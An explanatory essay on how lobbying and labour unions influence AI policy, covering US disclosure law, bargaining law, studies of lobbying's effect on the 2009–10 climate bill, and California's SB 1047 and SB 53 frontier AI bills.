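# Lobbying and labour unions as ways to shape AI development: how they work and whether they reduce AI risk

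## How lobbying and unions exert pressure, and how to tell whether risk falls

Lobbying is trying to influence a law, rule or official decision. Direct lobbying means contacting the lawmakers or officials who will decide, while grassroots lobbying means urging the public to press them. A labour union is an organisation of workers that negotiates with an employer on their behalf and can call a strike if talks fail. In the 2020s, AI became a subject of both lobbying and union bargaining. AI companies lobby over the laws that would govern them, groups worried about AI safety lobby for stricter laws, and unions bargain over software that monitors, rates or replaces their members.

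When a company, safety group or union says its campaign has made AI safer, its statement is weak evidence, because all of them have something to gain. Companies want to sell their products, safety groups raise money by warning of dangers, and unions need members and dues.

### How lobbying works

Much lobbying consists of supplying information. A legislator votes on hundreds of subjects with a small staff, and the firm that a bill would govern usually knows best what compliance would cost. Lobbyists bring that knowledge, along with vote counts, expert witnesses and often draft clauses or amendments that an aide can insert directly into a bill. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.* (Conway, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes corporate lobbying as both advancing a firm's private interests and conveying what the firm privately knows about a policy's costs and benefits. This information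 is useful but slanted, and officials can seldom check it. Regulation may then favour the industry it governs, which political scientists call regulatory capture.

A group with no special knowledge can still put pressure on representatives by mobilising voters. Grassroots campaigns ask people to phone, write to or visit their representatives, so that representatives think they could lose votes at the next election if they vote against what the campaign wants.

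Campaign donations play on the same worry. Among the 836 large US companies that Conway and colleagues studied, those that spent more on lobbying also tended to give more to campaigns. Donations rose before elections, while lobbying tended to rise when policymaking was busiest. These patterns fit the idea that firms use the two together, but they don't show that a donation buys a vote.

Lobbying usually continues after a law passes, because agencies fill in the detail. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US federal agency must normally publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone and consider them before it issues the final version. A comment that points out a legal flaw or a missing cost estimate can matter even if the agency dismisses it, because opponents of the rule can raise the same point in court. Economists have tried to measure how much lobbying affected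 the outcome of the US climate bill of 2009–10.

### What US lobbyists must disclose

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires paid lobbyists to report what they do but doesn't limit how much lobbying they can do. A lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. Both thresholds are adjusted for inflation, next in 2029, according to Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025).

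Spending above the threshold triggers the duty to register only if someone counts as a lobbyist. The Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as a paid person who makes more than one contact with a covered official and who, over some three-month period, spends at least 20% of their time for the client on lobbying. Covered officials include members of Congress, their staff, the president and political appointees in the executive branch, but not most senior career civil servants. The guidance gives the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for the same client. One speaks to officials but spends only 15% of her time for the client on lobbying, while the other spends 25% but speaks to no officials. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register, even if the client pays it more than $3,500.

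Those who do register must file a report each quarter. It lists the client, the issues and bills, the chambers and agencies contacted, the individual lobbyists, and total income or spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Twice a year they also report political contributions. They don't have to state which side of a bill they took or how much they spent on each bill, so a technology company's total may be mostly for work on tariffs or tax.

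Grassroots and state lobbying fall outside the Act's definition. In an example from the Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives, a corporation that wants a bypass around a city must report the cost of producing its lobbying plan, but not the cost of advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. Some organisations may instead choose to report under tax-law definitions, which include grassroots and state lobbying, and they cannot then subtract those sums. Two companies' totals can therefore cover different activities, which people who rank AI companies by federal lobbying spending do not always mention.

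The information lobbyists do report seems fairly reliable. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, sampled 101 quarterly reports and estimated that lobbyists could document the income or spending in 94% of all such reports. About 22% of reports may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's earlier government job, the item most relevant to tracking movement between government and industry. The law does not require GAO to look for organisations that never registered, so the audit does not show how much lobbying goes unreported. Enforcement is patchy. Officers of Congress sent prosecutors 12,391 referrals for missing reports covering the filing years 2016 to 2025, and lobbyists had resolved about 46% of them by December 2025.

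### Charities, advocacy nonprofits and super PACs

US law classifies organisations by what they may do in politics, and a single campaign often runs two or three types at once. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) sets out the rules for nonprofits. The numbers in the table are the sections of the tax code that each type is named after.

| Type | Lobbying | Elections | Donors |
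|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, 501(c)(3) | Limited | None | Gifts tax-deductible; names generally not public |
| Advocacy nonprofit, 501(c)(4) | Unlimited | Allowed, if not the primary activity | Gifts not deductible; names generally not public |
| Union, 501(c)(5), or trade association, 501(c)(6) | Unlimited | Allowed, if not the primary activity | No charitable deduction; names generally not public |
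| Super PAC | Limited | Unlimited independent spending | Gifts not deductible; names public |

By default, a charity may lobby only if lobbying is "no substantial part" of its activities, and there is no exact threshold for "substantial". Most charities can choose a spending test instead. It lets them spend on lobbying up to 20% of their first $500,000 of spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* shows that a charity reaches this ceiling when it spends $17 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year could spend $250,000 on lobbying, including no more than $62,500 on grassroots appeals. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess and may lose its tax exemption if it overspends persistently. Chung cites an estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities have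 chosen the test. Nonpartisan research may not count as lobbying, which gives think tanks considerable freedom to publish on AI risk while a bill is pending.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It can take money from individuals, corporations, unions and other committees, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Registering as a Super PAC*. Most of the money typically goes on "independent expenditures", which Political Law Briefing's *Setting Up and Operating a Federal Super PAC* defines as communications that expressly call for the election or defeat of an identified federal candidate. Although super PACs publish their donors' names, when a donor is an advocacy nonprofit, the public may learn the nonprofit's name but not who funded it.

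### How unions gain and use power

A union's bargaining power usually starts with recognition, meaning that the employer accepts, voluntarily or under legal order, that the union bargains for a group of staff. In the United States, the legal route is normally a vote run by the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces private-sector labour law. Recognition is followed by collective bargaining, in which the employer and the union negotiate terms that bind everyone in the group, including staff who never joined the union.

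According to the NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, an employer in talks with a union may not, with a few exceptions, change pay or hours before the talks reach agreement or deadlock, bypass the union to deal with staff directly, or withhold information the union needs. Access to information could matter a good deal for AI, since a union can hardly negotiate over a scheduling or monitoring system without knowing what it records. Unions have a matching duty to bargain in good faith, which the NLRB's *Collective bargaining* describes. Neither side has to agree to anything. An employer may bargain hard and, at a genuine deadlock, impose terms from its last offer.

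Breaking the duty to bargain also costs employers less than it might seem. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board Declines Strengthening Refusal-to-Bargain Remedies* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the NLRB declined to require compensation for workers whose employers unlawfully refuse to bargain while challenging a union's election win. An employer that expects to lose such a challenge can still use it to gain time.

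Unions get their leverage in talks from the threat of a strike. A strike's force depends on how much the employer loses each day and how easily it can find substitutes for the strikers. AI may weaken this leverage before unions have bargained over AI at all, because a firm whose software can do part of the strikers' work loses less in a walkout.

When a worker or the union believes that the employer has broken a signed contract, they file a grievance. Managers and union officials try to settle it in stages, and if they fail, a neutral arbitrator hears both sides and issues a binding ruling. The process is slow, but it provides a remedy if the employer breaks a promise such as not dismissing workers on the basis of software alone. A company's published AI principles lack that remedy. In exchange, US unions commonly promise not to strike while the contract runs.

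Much of continental Europe also has works councils, elected by all the employees of a workplace, whether or not they belong to a union. The law gives these councils rights to information and consultation and, on some subjects, a veto. German councils are among the strongest. An employer in Germany needs the council's agreement before introducing technical equipment that monitors staff behaviour or performance, and a conciliation board decides if the two cannot agree. German courts interpret this rule broadly enough to cover a lot of ordinary software. German councils may not call strikes, so their power comes from their legal rights.

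Unions also lobby, and lobbying can cover workers who have no union and subjects that no employer would discuss. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a November 2026 brief published jointly with the technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, argues that bargaining has already won limits on surveillance and protection against job loss. It urges Congress to strengthen bargaining through bills such as the PRO Act. The publishers are parties to the dispute, and a list of clauses won doesn't show that the workers fared better. Unions' effects on workers are better measured in older fields such as coal mining.

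### Why employers must bargain over pay but not over products

US law requires an employer to bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which lawyers call mandatory subjects. Any other lawful subject is "permissive", meaning that either side may raise it and the two may include it in an enforceable contract, but neither may insist on it to the point of deadlock. The U.S. Supreme Court established this distinction in 1958, in *NLRB v. Borg-Warner*. In practice, it determines which demands a union can back with a strike. A union may strike for a limit on working hours, for example, but it may not hold up a contract until the employer redesigns a product.

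The U.S. Supreme Court's *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981) shows the reasoning most clearly. The company cleaned a Brooklyn nursing home for its costs plus a weekly fee, which had fallen from $500 to $250. It was losing money, and gave up the contract after asking for the old fee and not getting it. About 35 workers lost their jobs, four months after they had voted for a union. The company refused to discuss the decision, and the Court held by seven votes to two that it was not required to.

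The majority thought that decisions about advertising, financing, and product type and design have only "an indirect and attenuated impact" on employment, so management may make them alone. The order of layoffs, production quotas and work rules are almost entirely about employment, so management must bargain over them. Closing part of a business is harder to classify, since it ends jobs for reasons that may have nothing to do with labour, so the Court weighed the benefit of bargaining against the burden on the business. The majority argued that managers may need speed and secrecy, while a union would mostly seek delay and could still raise job security when it bargained over the *effects* of the closure. The company did have to bargain over those effects, and it later agreed to severance pay. Justice Brennan, in dissent, objected that the test considered management's interests but not the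 workers'.

Decisions about AI fall on both sides of this line, and some are hard to place. Which models a company trains, and whether it sells them to a defence ministry, look like decisions about products and customers, so a union probably could not compel an AI company to bargain over them. Rules on software that monitors or disciplines staff look like working conditions. Replacing staff with AI could fall on either side, and the Court expressly took no view on automation in its 1981 opinion. A union would point to *Fibreboard*, a 1964 case in which the Court required bargaining because the employer had merely replaced its maintenance staff with a contractor's employees doing the same work. The employer would reply that an AI system requires capital and changes how the business runs. The NLRB warns that such questions can be legally difficult. Even an employer that wins the argument must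 bargain over the effects of its decision, such as severance pay.

### Three kinds of risk

Employers have a duty to bargain over working conditions but mostly not over products, so a union can more easily force talks about AI's effects on working conditions than about the dangers of a company's AI products. Campaigners tend to overlook this difference when they speak of "AI risk" in general.

*Catastrophic AI risk* is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or permanent loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because it acts against human intent. This risk depends largely on what frontier developers do, meaning the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *Deployment harm* is injury, unfair treatment, surveillance or job loss caused by AI systems in use, such as when a driverless lorry hits a cyclist or a hiring program marks down applicants over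 fifty. *Military or state misuse* is the use of AI by armed forces, police or other arms of government to kill unlawfully or to spy on and coerce people. These categories can overlap. For example, a regime that used AI to make its rule permanent would count as both a catastrophe and state misuse.

Reducing one of these risks may not reduce the others. A contract clause that stops an employer from dismissing staff on a program's recommendation protects those staff but doesn't make an engineered virus less likely. A law that makes developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophe doesn't change warehouse quotas. When employees persuade their company to give up a military contract, the company changes its own part in state misuse, but the total may not fall if a less careful competitor takes the work.

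### A four-step test

For a campaign to lower a risk, it has to change a rule or decision, the new rule has to change what companies or governments do, and the new conduct has to make the bad outcome less likely. Any new harms then come off the result. As a formula:

**Net reduction in risk = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × r) − h**

1. p₁ is the amount by which the campaign raised the chance of the rule or decision. This is its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A law that was going to pass anyway scores zero, however hard its supporters worked.
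2. p₂ is the chance that the rule, once in force, makes people act differently. It is low when the rule writes existing practice into law, or when nobody enforces it.
3. p₃ is the chance that the changed conduct lowers the risk at all, and r is the share of the risk that it removes if it does.
4. h is the expected new harm, in the same units as r.

Suppose a campaign backs a law that would make frontier developers let outside experts test each model before release. All the numbers here are illustrative. The campaign raises the law's chance of passing from 30% to 50%, so p₁ is 0.2. If the law passes, it has a 50% chance of changing how developers test (p₂ = 0.5). Better testing has a 40% chance of helping (p₃ = 0.4), in which case it removes a tenth of the catastrophic risk (r = 0.1). The product is 0.004, or 0.4% of the risk. But suppose passing the law also makes legislators feel they have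 dealt with AI, so a stronger bill fails, which adds 1% to the risk. The expected harm is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, so the net gain is 0.2% of the risk. If the risk was 5% to begin with, the campaign has cut it by one chance in ten thousand, which may still be worth a lot when the outcome is mass death.

If industry lobbyists win an exemption that covers nearly every model, p₂ falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The benefit, which depends on every link, shrinks tenfold to 0.04% of the risk. This particular harm depends only on the first link, so its expected size stays at 0.2%, and the campaign now makes matters slightly worse. Even if the campaign took passage from impossible to certain (p₁ = 1), the benefit would rise only to 0.2%, while the harm would rise to 1%.

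Such numbers are not available for real campaigns, and some effects skip a step. A company may change its conduct because of a bill that failed, hoping to head off the next one, in which case the campaign changed the company's decision directly. Some links are also easier to observe than others. Votes and amendments are recorded, and inspections or company documents can show whether conduct changed. The evidence that risk fell depends on the kind of risk. For deployment harms, researchers can count crashes, injuries and dismissals before and after a rule. Prevented catastrophes cannot be observed, so for catastrophic risk the third link rests on argument about whether the required conduct would work, and the lack of a measured fall in risk does not prove that a campaign failed.

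## The 2009–10 US climate bill: measuring what lobbying changes

It is hard to measure how much a campaign changed the chance of a decision, the quantity p₁ in the four-step test, because nobody can rerun a vote without the lobbyists. Comparing heavily and lightly lobbied bills doesn't isolate the effect of lobbying. Companies spend most when a bill matters to them and could go either way, so close fights would attract heavy spending even if the spending had no effect. One of the few attempts to estimate the effect on a single bill concerns the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, known as Waxman–Markey after the two Democrats who wrote it.

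### The bill and its lobbyists

Waxman–Markey would have required US greenhouse gas emissions to fall 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below it by 2050. Its main tool was cap and trade, in which the government would issue a fixed number of emission permits, some of them free, and companies could buy and sell them. A company that could cut emissions cheaply would do so and sell its spare permits to one that couldn't, while total emissions stayed under the cap.

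The House of Representatives passed the bill in the summer of 2009. The Democrats abandoned it a year later, when they were a few votes short in the Senate. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* lists the usual explanations: President Obama's decision to put health care first, the rise of the Tea Party movement, and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which cost the Democrats the majority they needed to overcome a filibuster.

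Lobbying was another suspected cause of the bill's failure. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it, about 14% of all federal lobbying spending in 2009–10. *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) reports that no other policy between 2000 and 2016 attracted as much. *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* (McMahon) lists the largest spenders on both sides. Among firms that stood to lose, FedEx spent $35.8 million, Boeing $27.7 million and the utility American Electric Power $14.1 million. Among those that stood to gain, General Electric spent $53.7 million, the Californian utility PG&E $49.7 million and Chevron $18 million. Disclosure reports give only totals, so figures like these depend on how researchers split the totals between bills.

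### From share prices to a probability

Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, first estimated what each firm stood to gain or lose from the bill. They used a prediction market, in which people bet on whether the bill would become law, because they didn't want to rely on the firms' own statements. If a contract that pays $1 on passage trades at 40 cents, bettors think the chance is about 40%. Meng and Rode checked whether each firm's shares tended to rise or fall when the odds of passage rose.

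Suppose the odds go up by 10 percentage points and a firm's shares fall by 0.3% more than the wider market can explain. Going from no chance of passage to certainty would then cost the firm about ten times as much, or 3% of its value. For a firm worth $20 billion, that is a stake of $600 million. (These numbers are illustrative.)

Meng and Rode then compared the stakes with what the firms spent. They found a clear relationship, which differed between expected winners and expected losers. To estimate influence from it, they used a game-theoretic model in which each firm lobbies for its own benefit. In models of this kind, a firm keeps spending until another dollar would bring it less than a dollar of expected gain. If the firm with $600 million at stake has reached that point, another $1 million would bring it about $1 million of expected gain, so it would shift the bill's chances by about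 1/600, or 0.17 percentage points. Applying this reasoning to many firms lets the researchers estimate roughly how much lobbying money changes the bill's chances.

By this estimate, firms that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than firms that expected to gain, although the expected winners spent at least as much. The losers may have organised better, known more about the bill's consequences or had more related issues to lobby on, but Meng and Rode could not tell which from their data. UC Santa Barbara's *Climate Undermined by Lobbying* reports that lobbying by both sides together cut the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%.

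To put a price on those 13 points, Meng and Rode took the emissions that the law would have prevented and multiplied them by the Obama administration's estimate of the damage that each tonne does worldwide. This came to $467 billion in 2018 dollars. The rest is one multiplication:

**0.13 × $467 billion ≈ $60 billion**

That is about $86 of expected climate damage for every dollar of lobbying. This figure is an average over two possibilities. Either lobbying made the bill fail and caused the full $467 billion in damage, or the bill would have failed anyway and lobbying caused none.

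By the same figures, the bill had a 45% chance of failing without lobbying and a 58% chance with it. If the net effect of lobbying could only hurt the bill, there is about a 22% chance (13/58) that the failed bill would have passed without lobbying. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, the Chicago energy institute where Rode worked, suggests that lobbying may be "the simple answer" to why the bill failed, but the estimate doesn't support a claim that strong.

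The estimate is also uncertain. Meng and Rode inferred influence from companies' behaviour and never observed a senator changing position. If firms lobby out of habit or overrate their lobbyists, the model measures what firms believed about lobbying, which may differ greatly from its actual effect. Other news, such as the 2010 BP oil spill, could also have distorted the estimate by changing both the bill's chances of passing and oil companies' share prices for reasons unrelated to what the bill would cost them. McMahon also notes that the data cover only publicly listed firms, which accounted for about 86% of lobbying spending on the bill. Environmental groups are missing, and if their lobbying helped the bill, the net effect of all lobbying was smaller than 13 percentage points.

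The $467 billion estimate is also open to challenge. It assumes that the law would have cut emissions as forecast, and it leaves out the cost of those cuts. It also compares the law with no policy, but the Obama administration responded to the bill's failure by regulating emissions under the Environmental Protection Agency's existing powers. To the extent that those rules prevented the same emissions, the bill's failure cost less than the estimate implies.

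### How often the richer side wins

The climate bill attracted more lobbying than any other policy in 17 years, so it is a poor guide to lobbying in general. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) tried to avoid picking dramatic cases. They sampled organisations from federal lobbying reports, with more active organisations more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the most recent issue they had dealt with. This gave them 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

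After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues, and after four years it had still not changed on 58. Of the 40 issues where policy had changed by then, most (27) saw significant change and 13 saw modest change.

Money was a bad predictor of who won. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47%. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that if money bought influence, the side that spent more should win 80% of the time, or at least 60%. But these comparisons cover only 64 issues, so a measured 52% is compatible with a true rate between about 40% and 64%. This is strong evidence against 80% but doesn't rule out 60%.

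They leave open the possibility that money matters, because the two sides usually end up with similar resources. Rich opponents tend to organise against a rich group's proposals, and most coalitions contain both rich and poor groups. The gap was large on only 19 issues. Defenders of existing policy were much richer on seven of these and succeeded in protecting it on six, while the side that wanted change was much richer on the other 12 and got some change on five.

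The difference between six in seven and five in twelve reflects the advantage of the status quo. A bill has to get through committees, both chambers and the president's office, and its opponents need to stop it only once. Its supporters must also persuade busy legislators to take it up. The status quo's advantage depends heavily on the president's position. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was.

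The status quo is also partly a product of earlier lobbying. Banks that profit from a student loan scheme they helped to shape only need to defeat reforms. Rich interests may therefore have done very well in the past even if money is only weakly linked to new wins. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) adds that total spending may cancel out while the positions of a few entrenched groups still matter, as the political scientist Martin Gilens found. Baumgartner and colleagues looked for a similar effect but found that having more of *Fortune* magazine's 25 most powerful lobbies on a side did not make that side more likely to win.

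Unions did worse against business than other groups did. Business won nine of the 11 issues on which it faced organised labour, and nine of the 16 on which it faced coalitions of citizen groups with unions or professional associations. The numbers are small, but they give unions some reason to look for allies outside the labour movement when they lobby.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, objects that campaigns succeeded more often as time passed, so a study longer than four years might have found that most achieve something. More seriously, the correlation between money and winning doesn't measure the effect of spending. If groups spend most when they are in danger of losing, their spending could help them a lot and still show no correlation with success. Baumgartner and colleagues recognise that spending depends on the fight, but their comparisons of rich and poor sides can't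 solve this problem.

### Small effects and large returns

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, addressed this problem by modelling the decision to spend money on lobbying. Kang collected 538 energy proposals that members of Congress introduced in 2007 and 2008, of which 45 became law, and sorted the biggest energy lobbies into four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables. Kang tracked individual proposals because a proposal can become law even after the bill that contained it fails. For example, a tax credit for solar power first appeared in a failed energy bill and then became law as part of the 2008 bank rescue.

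In Kang's model, a proposal's chance of becoming law is

**p = (π + F) / (1 + F + A)**

1. π is the chance without any lobbying.
2. F is the weight of lobbying for the proposal.
3. A is the weight of lobbying against it.

Kang calculated F and A by raising each coalition's spending to a power of about 0.29 and scaling the result, so doubling a coalition's spending increases its F or A by only about 22%. With Kang's estimates, $3 million from a single supporter gives F = 0.0005, which raises the chance of a proposal that would otherwise certainly fail (π = 0) to 0.05%. The same sum from a single opponent gives A = 0.012, which lowers the chance of a proposal that would otherwise certainly pass (π = 1) to 98.8%. Each side's spending has its largest effect in these cases. On average, all the lobbying on a proposal changed its chance by 0.05 percentage points.

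Lobbying still paid well because the stakes were so large. Kang estimated average returns of 137% to 152%, so a coalition got back each dollar it spent plus about $1.40 to $1.50. The average proposal was worth about $800 million to the coal coalition, which spent about $290,000 on each one it lobbied. If that money raised its chance of success by 0.09 percentage points, the expected benefit was $720,000, for a net gain of $430,000, or 148%. A company can therefore have good reason to lobby even if it almost never changes the outcome, and a large lobbying budget is weak evidence of large influence.

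This result depends partly on the model's assumptions. In the model, a coalition lobbies only when it expects to gain more than it spends, so the estimated returns had to be positive, and only their size could vary. Kang had no data on spending for each proposal and had to infer it from totals. The greater power of opponents is also uncertain, since it can disappear when Kang uses a different formula for p. The estimates cover only proposals that reached Congress, so they miss any influence energy companies have if their presence in Washington stops legislators from introducing some proposals.

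### Helping legislators who already agree

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, although they would focus on undecided legislators if their main aim were to change minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by treating lobbying as free labour for legislators, who support many causes but have time to work on only a few. Suppose a legislator's staff would need 50 hours to prepare an amendment and can spare 20. If a lobbyist supplies the research, a draft and a list of persuadable colleagues, the amendment goes ahead. The legislator then works harder on the group's issue than she otherwise would have, even though nobody has changed her mind or bought her vote.

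The theory also helps explain why think tanks with no campaign money or mass membership still get meetings, since they bring useful work. It also fits the size of donations, which look far too small to be bribes. Hall and Deardorff cite an estimate that farm groups secured votes on a 1985 farm bill with extra contributions of only $180. Baumgartner and colleagues' interviews are consistent with the theory too. About 40% of the advocates they identified were government officials, who often worked with outside groups as a team, and sides allied with committee leaders or similar officials did somewhat better.

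The theory gives no estimate of how much the help achieves. Lobbyists might meet with allied legislators simply because those legislators agree to see them, so the pattern of meetings would look the same even if the help made no difference. Hall and Deardorff also accept that lobbyists sometimes try to persuade or trade, but think the conditions for it are uncommon.

### Reconciling 13 points with a twentieth of a point

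Meng and Rode's estimate is about 260 times Kang's average, but the two studies covered very different cases. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on Waxman–Markey, while each coalition spent a few hundred thousand dollars on a typical energy proposal. Waxman–Markey had also passed one chamber and had a near-even chance of becoming law, while more than 70% of Kang's proposals never reached the floor of either chamber. Part of the gap may arise because Meng and Rode studied a whole bill, since Kang's estimate rises from 0.05 to 0.14 percentage points when the same model is applied to bills. Lobbying probably has little effect on most proposals' chances but can matter a good deal for the few that are close to passing.

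All three sets of estimates suggest that blocking proposals is easier than enacting them. The best evidence for this is Baumgartner and colleagues' count of outcomes, which doesn't depend on a model of how firms behave. But the count doesn't show that lobbyists caused the failures, because most proposals would fail even without organised opposition.

### What may not carry over to AI

Meng and Rode's method would be hard to repeat for an AI law. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies when US states debated their first laws on frontier AI, so they had no public share price to study. Google and Microsoft were publicly traded, but both are so large and sell so many things that one safety law might barely move their shares. The method also leaves out nonprofits, which would matter more for AI because they make up much of one side of the debate. Catastrophic AI risk also has no equivalent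 of the $467 billion. Economists disagree about the damage done by a tonne of carbon, but they can estimate it from harvests, deaths and lost output.

The status quo advantage should carry over better, but it doesn't always favour the same side. Where no AI law exists, it helps companies that oppose one. Once states have passed AI laws, it helps supporters of those laws, who only have to block any new federal statute that companies seek to override them. AI systems can also improve a great deal in the two years that a bill spends in committee, so delaying a bill may help its opponents almost as much as defeating it.

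Hall and Deardorff's theory suggests that small safety groups could have some influence. Few legislators have staff who understand how companies train and test AI models, so a group with technical knowledge but little money could be useful to a legislator who already cares about AI safety. However, companies can offer their own allies the same kind of help, and can afford to provide more of it.

Meng and Rode also suggest softening opposition by giving more free permits to the firms that stand to lose. In a cap-and-trade scheme, this does little harm to the climate because free permits change who pays but leave the cap on total emissions the same. By contrast, exempting a developer from an AI safety law to win its support reduces the protection the law provides.

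## California and New York: safety groups and industry lobby over frontier AI laws

California, New York and Illinois were the first US states to pass laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI models. In all three, advocacy groups wanted a new law and most trade associations wanted a weaker one or none, so industry had the advantage of defending the status quo. The first attempt was a California bill that the legislature passed and the governor vetoed.

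### SB 1047 and its sponsors

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. No known model was then that large. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the bill required a developer, before training, to protect the model from theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that named the tests it would run. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage or mass deaths from a biological weapon. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

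Three organisations sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop and promote it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research charity, Encode Justice is a youth movement, and Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic policy. Fortune (2024) reported that the charity behind the Action Fund got money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder with ties to the effective altruism movement. Opponents used that link to present the bill as the project of a small ideological group.

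Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, also backed the bill, and the Senate Judiciary Committee recorded support from technology companies and labour organisations. SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, and more than a hundred Hollywood actors, writers and directors urged the governor to sign it. One of the sponsors published a poll in which 77% of Californians wanted companies to be required to test their models for safety risks. A sponsor's poll is weak evidence, though, because the sponsor chooses the wording.

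The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and the developers Meta and OpenAI. Some academic AI researchers and eight California members of Congress also opposed the bill. In a letter quoted by CalChamber (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren argued that it concentrated on hypothetical dangers and neglected existing ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. She also worried that it would harm open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, because their developers can't control what others do with them. The AI researcher Andrew Ng told KQED that start-ups would end up hiring lawyers and auditors instead of engineers.

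In its analysis, the committee answered some of these points by noting that the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled and that the $100 million threshold excluded almost every start-up. It also argued that the required risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. This made SB 1047 look reasonable, but it also implied that part of the bill would only have written existing practice into law.

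### Concessions and a veto

The first amendments, which the committee made in June 2024, tightened the bill by removing an exemption for models that their developers judged safe and by requiring outside auditors. In August legislators weakened it, largely as Anthropic had proposed. They dropped a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division, replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", removed the threat of perjury charges, and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. For modified models, they limited the bill to companies that spend at least $10 million on the modification (Andrews, *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*).

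The concessions won over few opponents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. OpenAI and Meta stayed opposed. After the August changes, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) urged legislators to vote "no", arguing that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill and that AI needed a national approach.

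The legislature passed it anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and argued that regulation should rest on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

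The objection about size can't have been decisive, because the bill Newsom signed a year later uses the same computing threshold and puts most of its duties only on developers with large revenues. The objection about evidence explains the veto better, since the later law demands much less and so is less of a burden if the feared risks turn out to be small. Lobbying may also have mattered. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, emphasises the letter from the eight members of Congress. But nobody has estimated how likely Newsom was to sign without that pressure, so the opponents' effect is unknown.

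### From an expert report to SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up a working group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies would disclose how they manage risks and report serious incidents, and the law would protect employees who spoke out. The group endorsed no particular bill, but its report gave Wiener a list of measures that Newsom would find hard to reject.

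In July 2025 Wiener used that list to expand SB 53, until then a narrow bill on whistleblowers and public computing. Encode and Economic Security California Action were again sponsors, joined by a new group, the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI voiced concerns, and Elon Musk's xAI took no public position, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). Most of the open opposition came from trade associations.

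Legislators then cut the bill in early September, a few days before the final vote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) states that they did so "to address opposition concerns", and lists what changed:

- Outside audits, which would have begun in 2030, disappeared.
- The revenue threshold for the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million a year.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
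- The attorney general lost the power to update which developers the law covers.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection.
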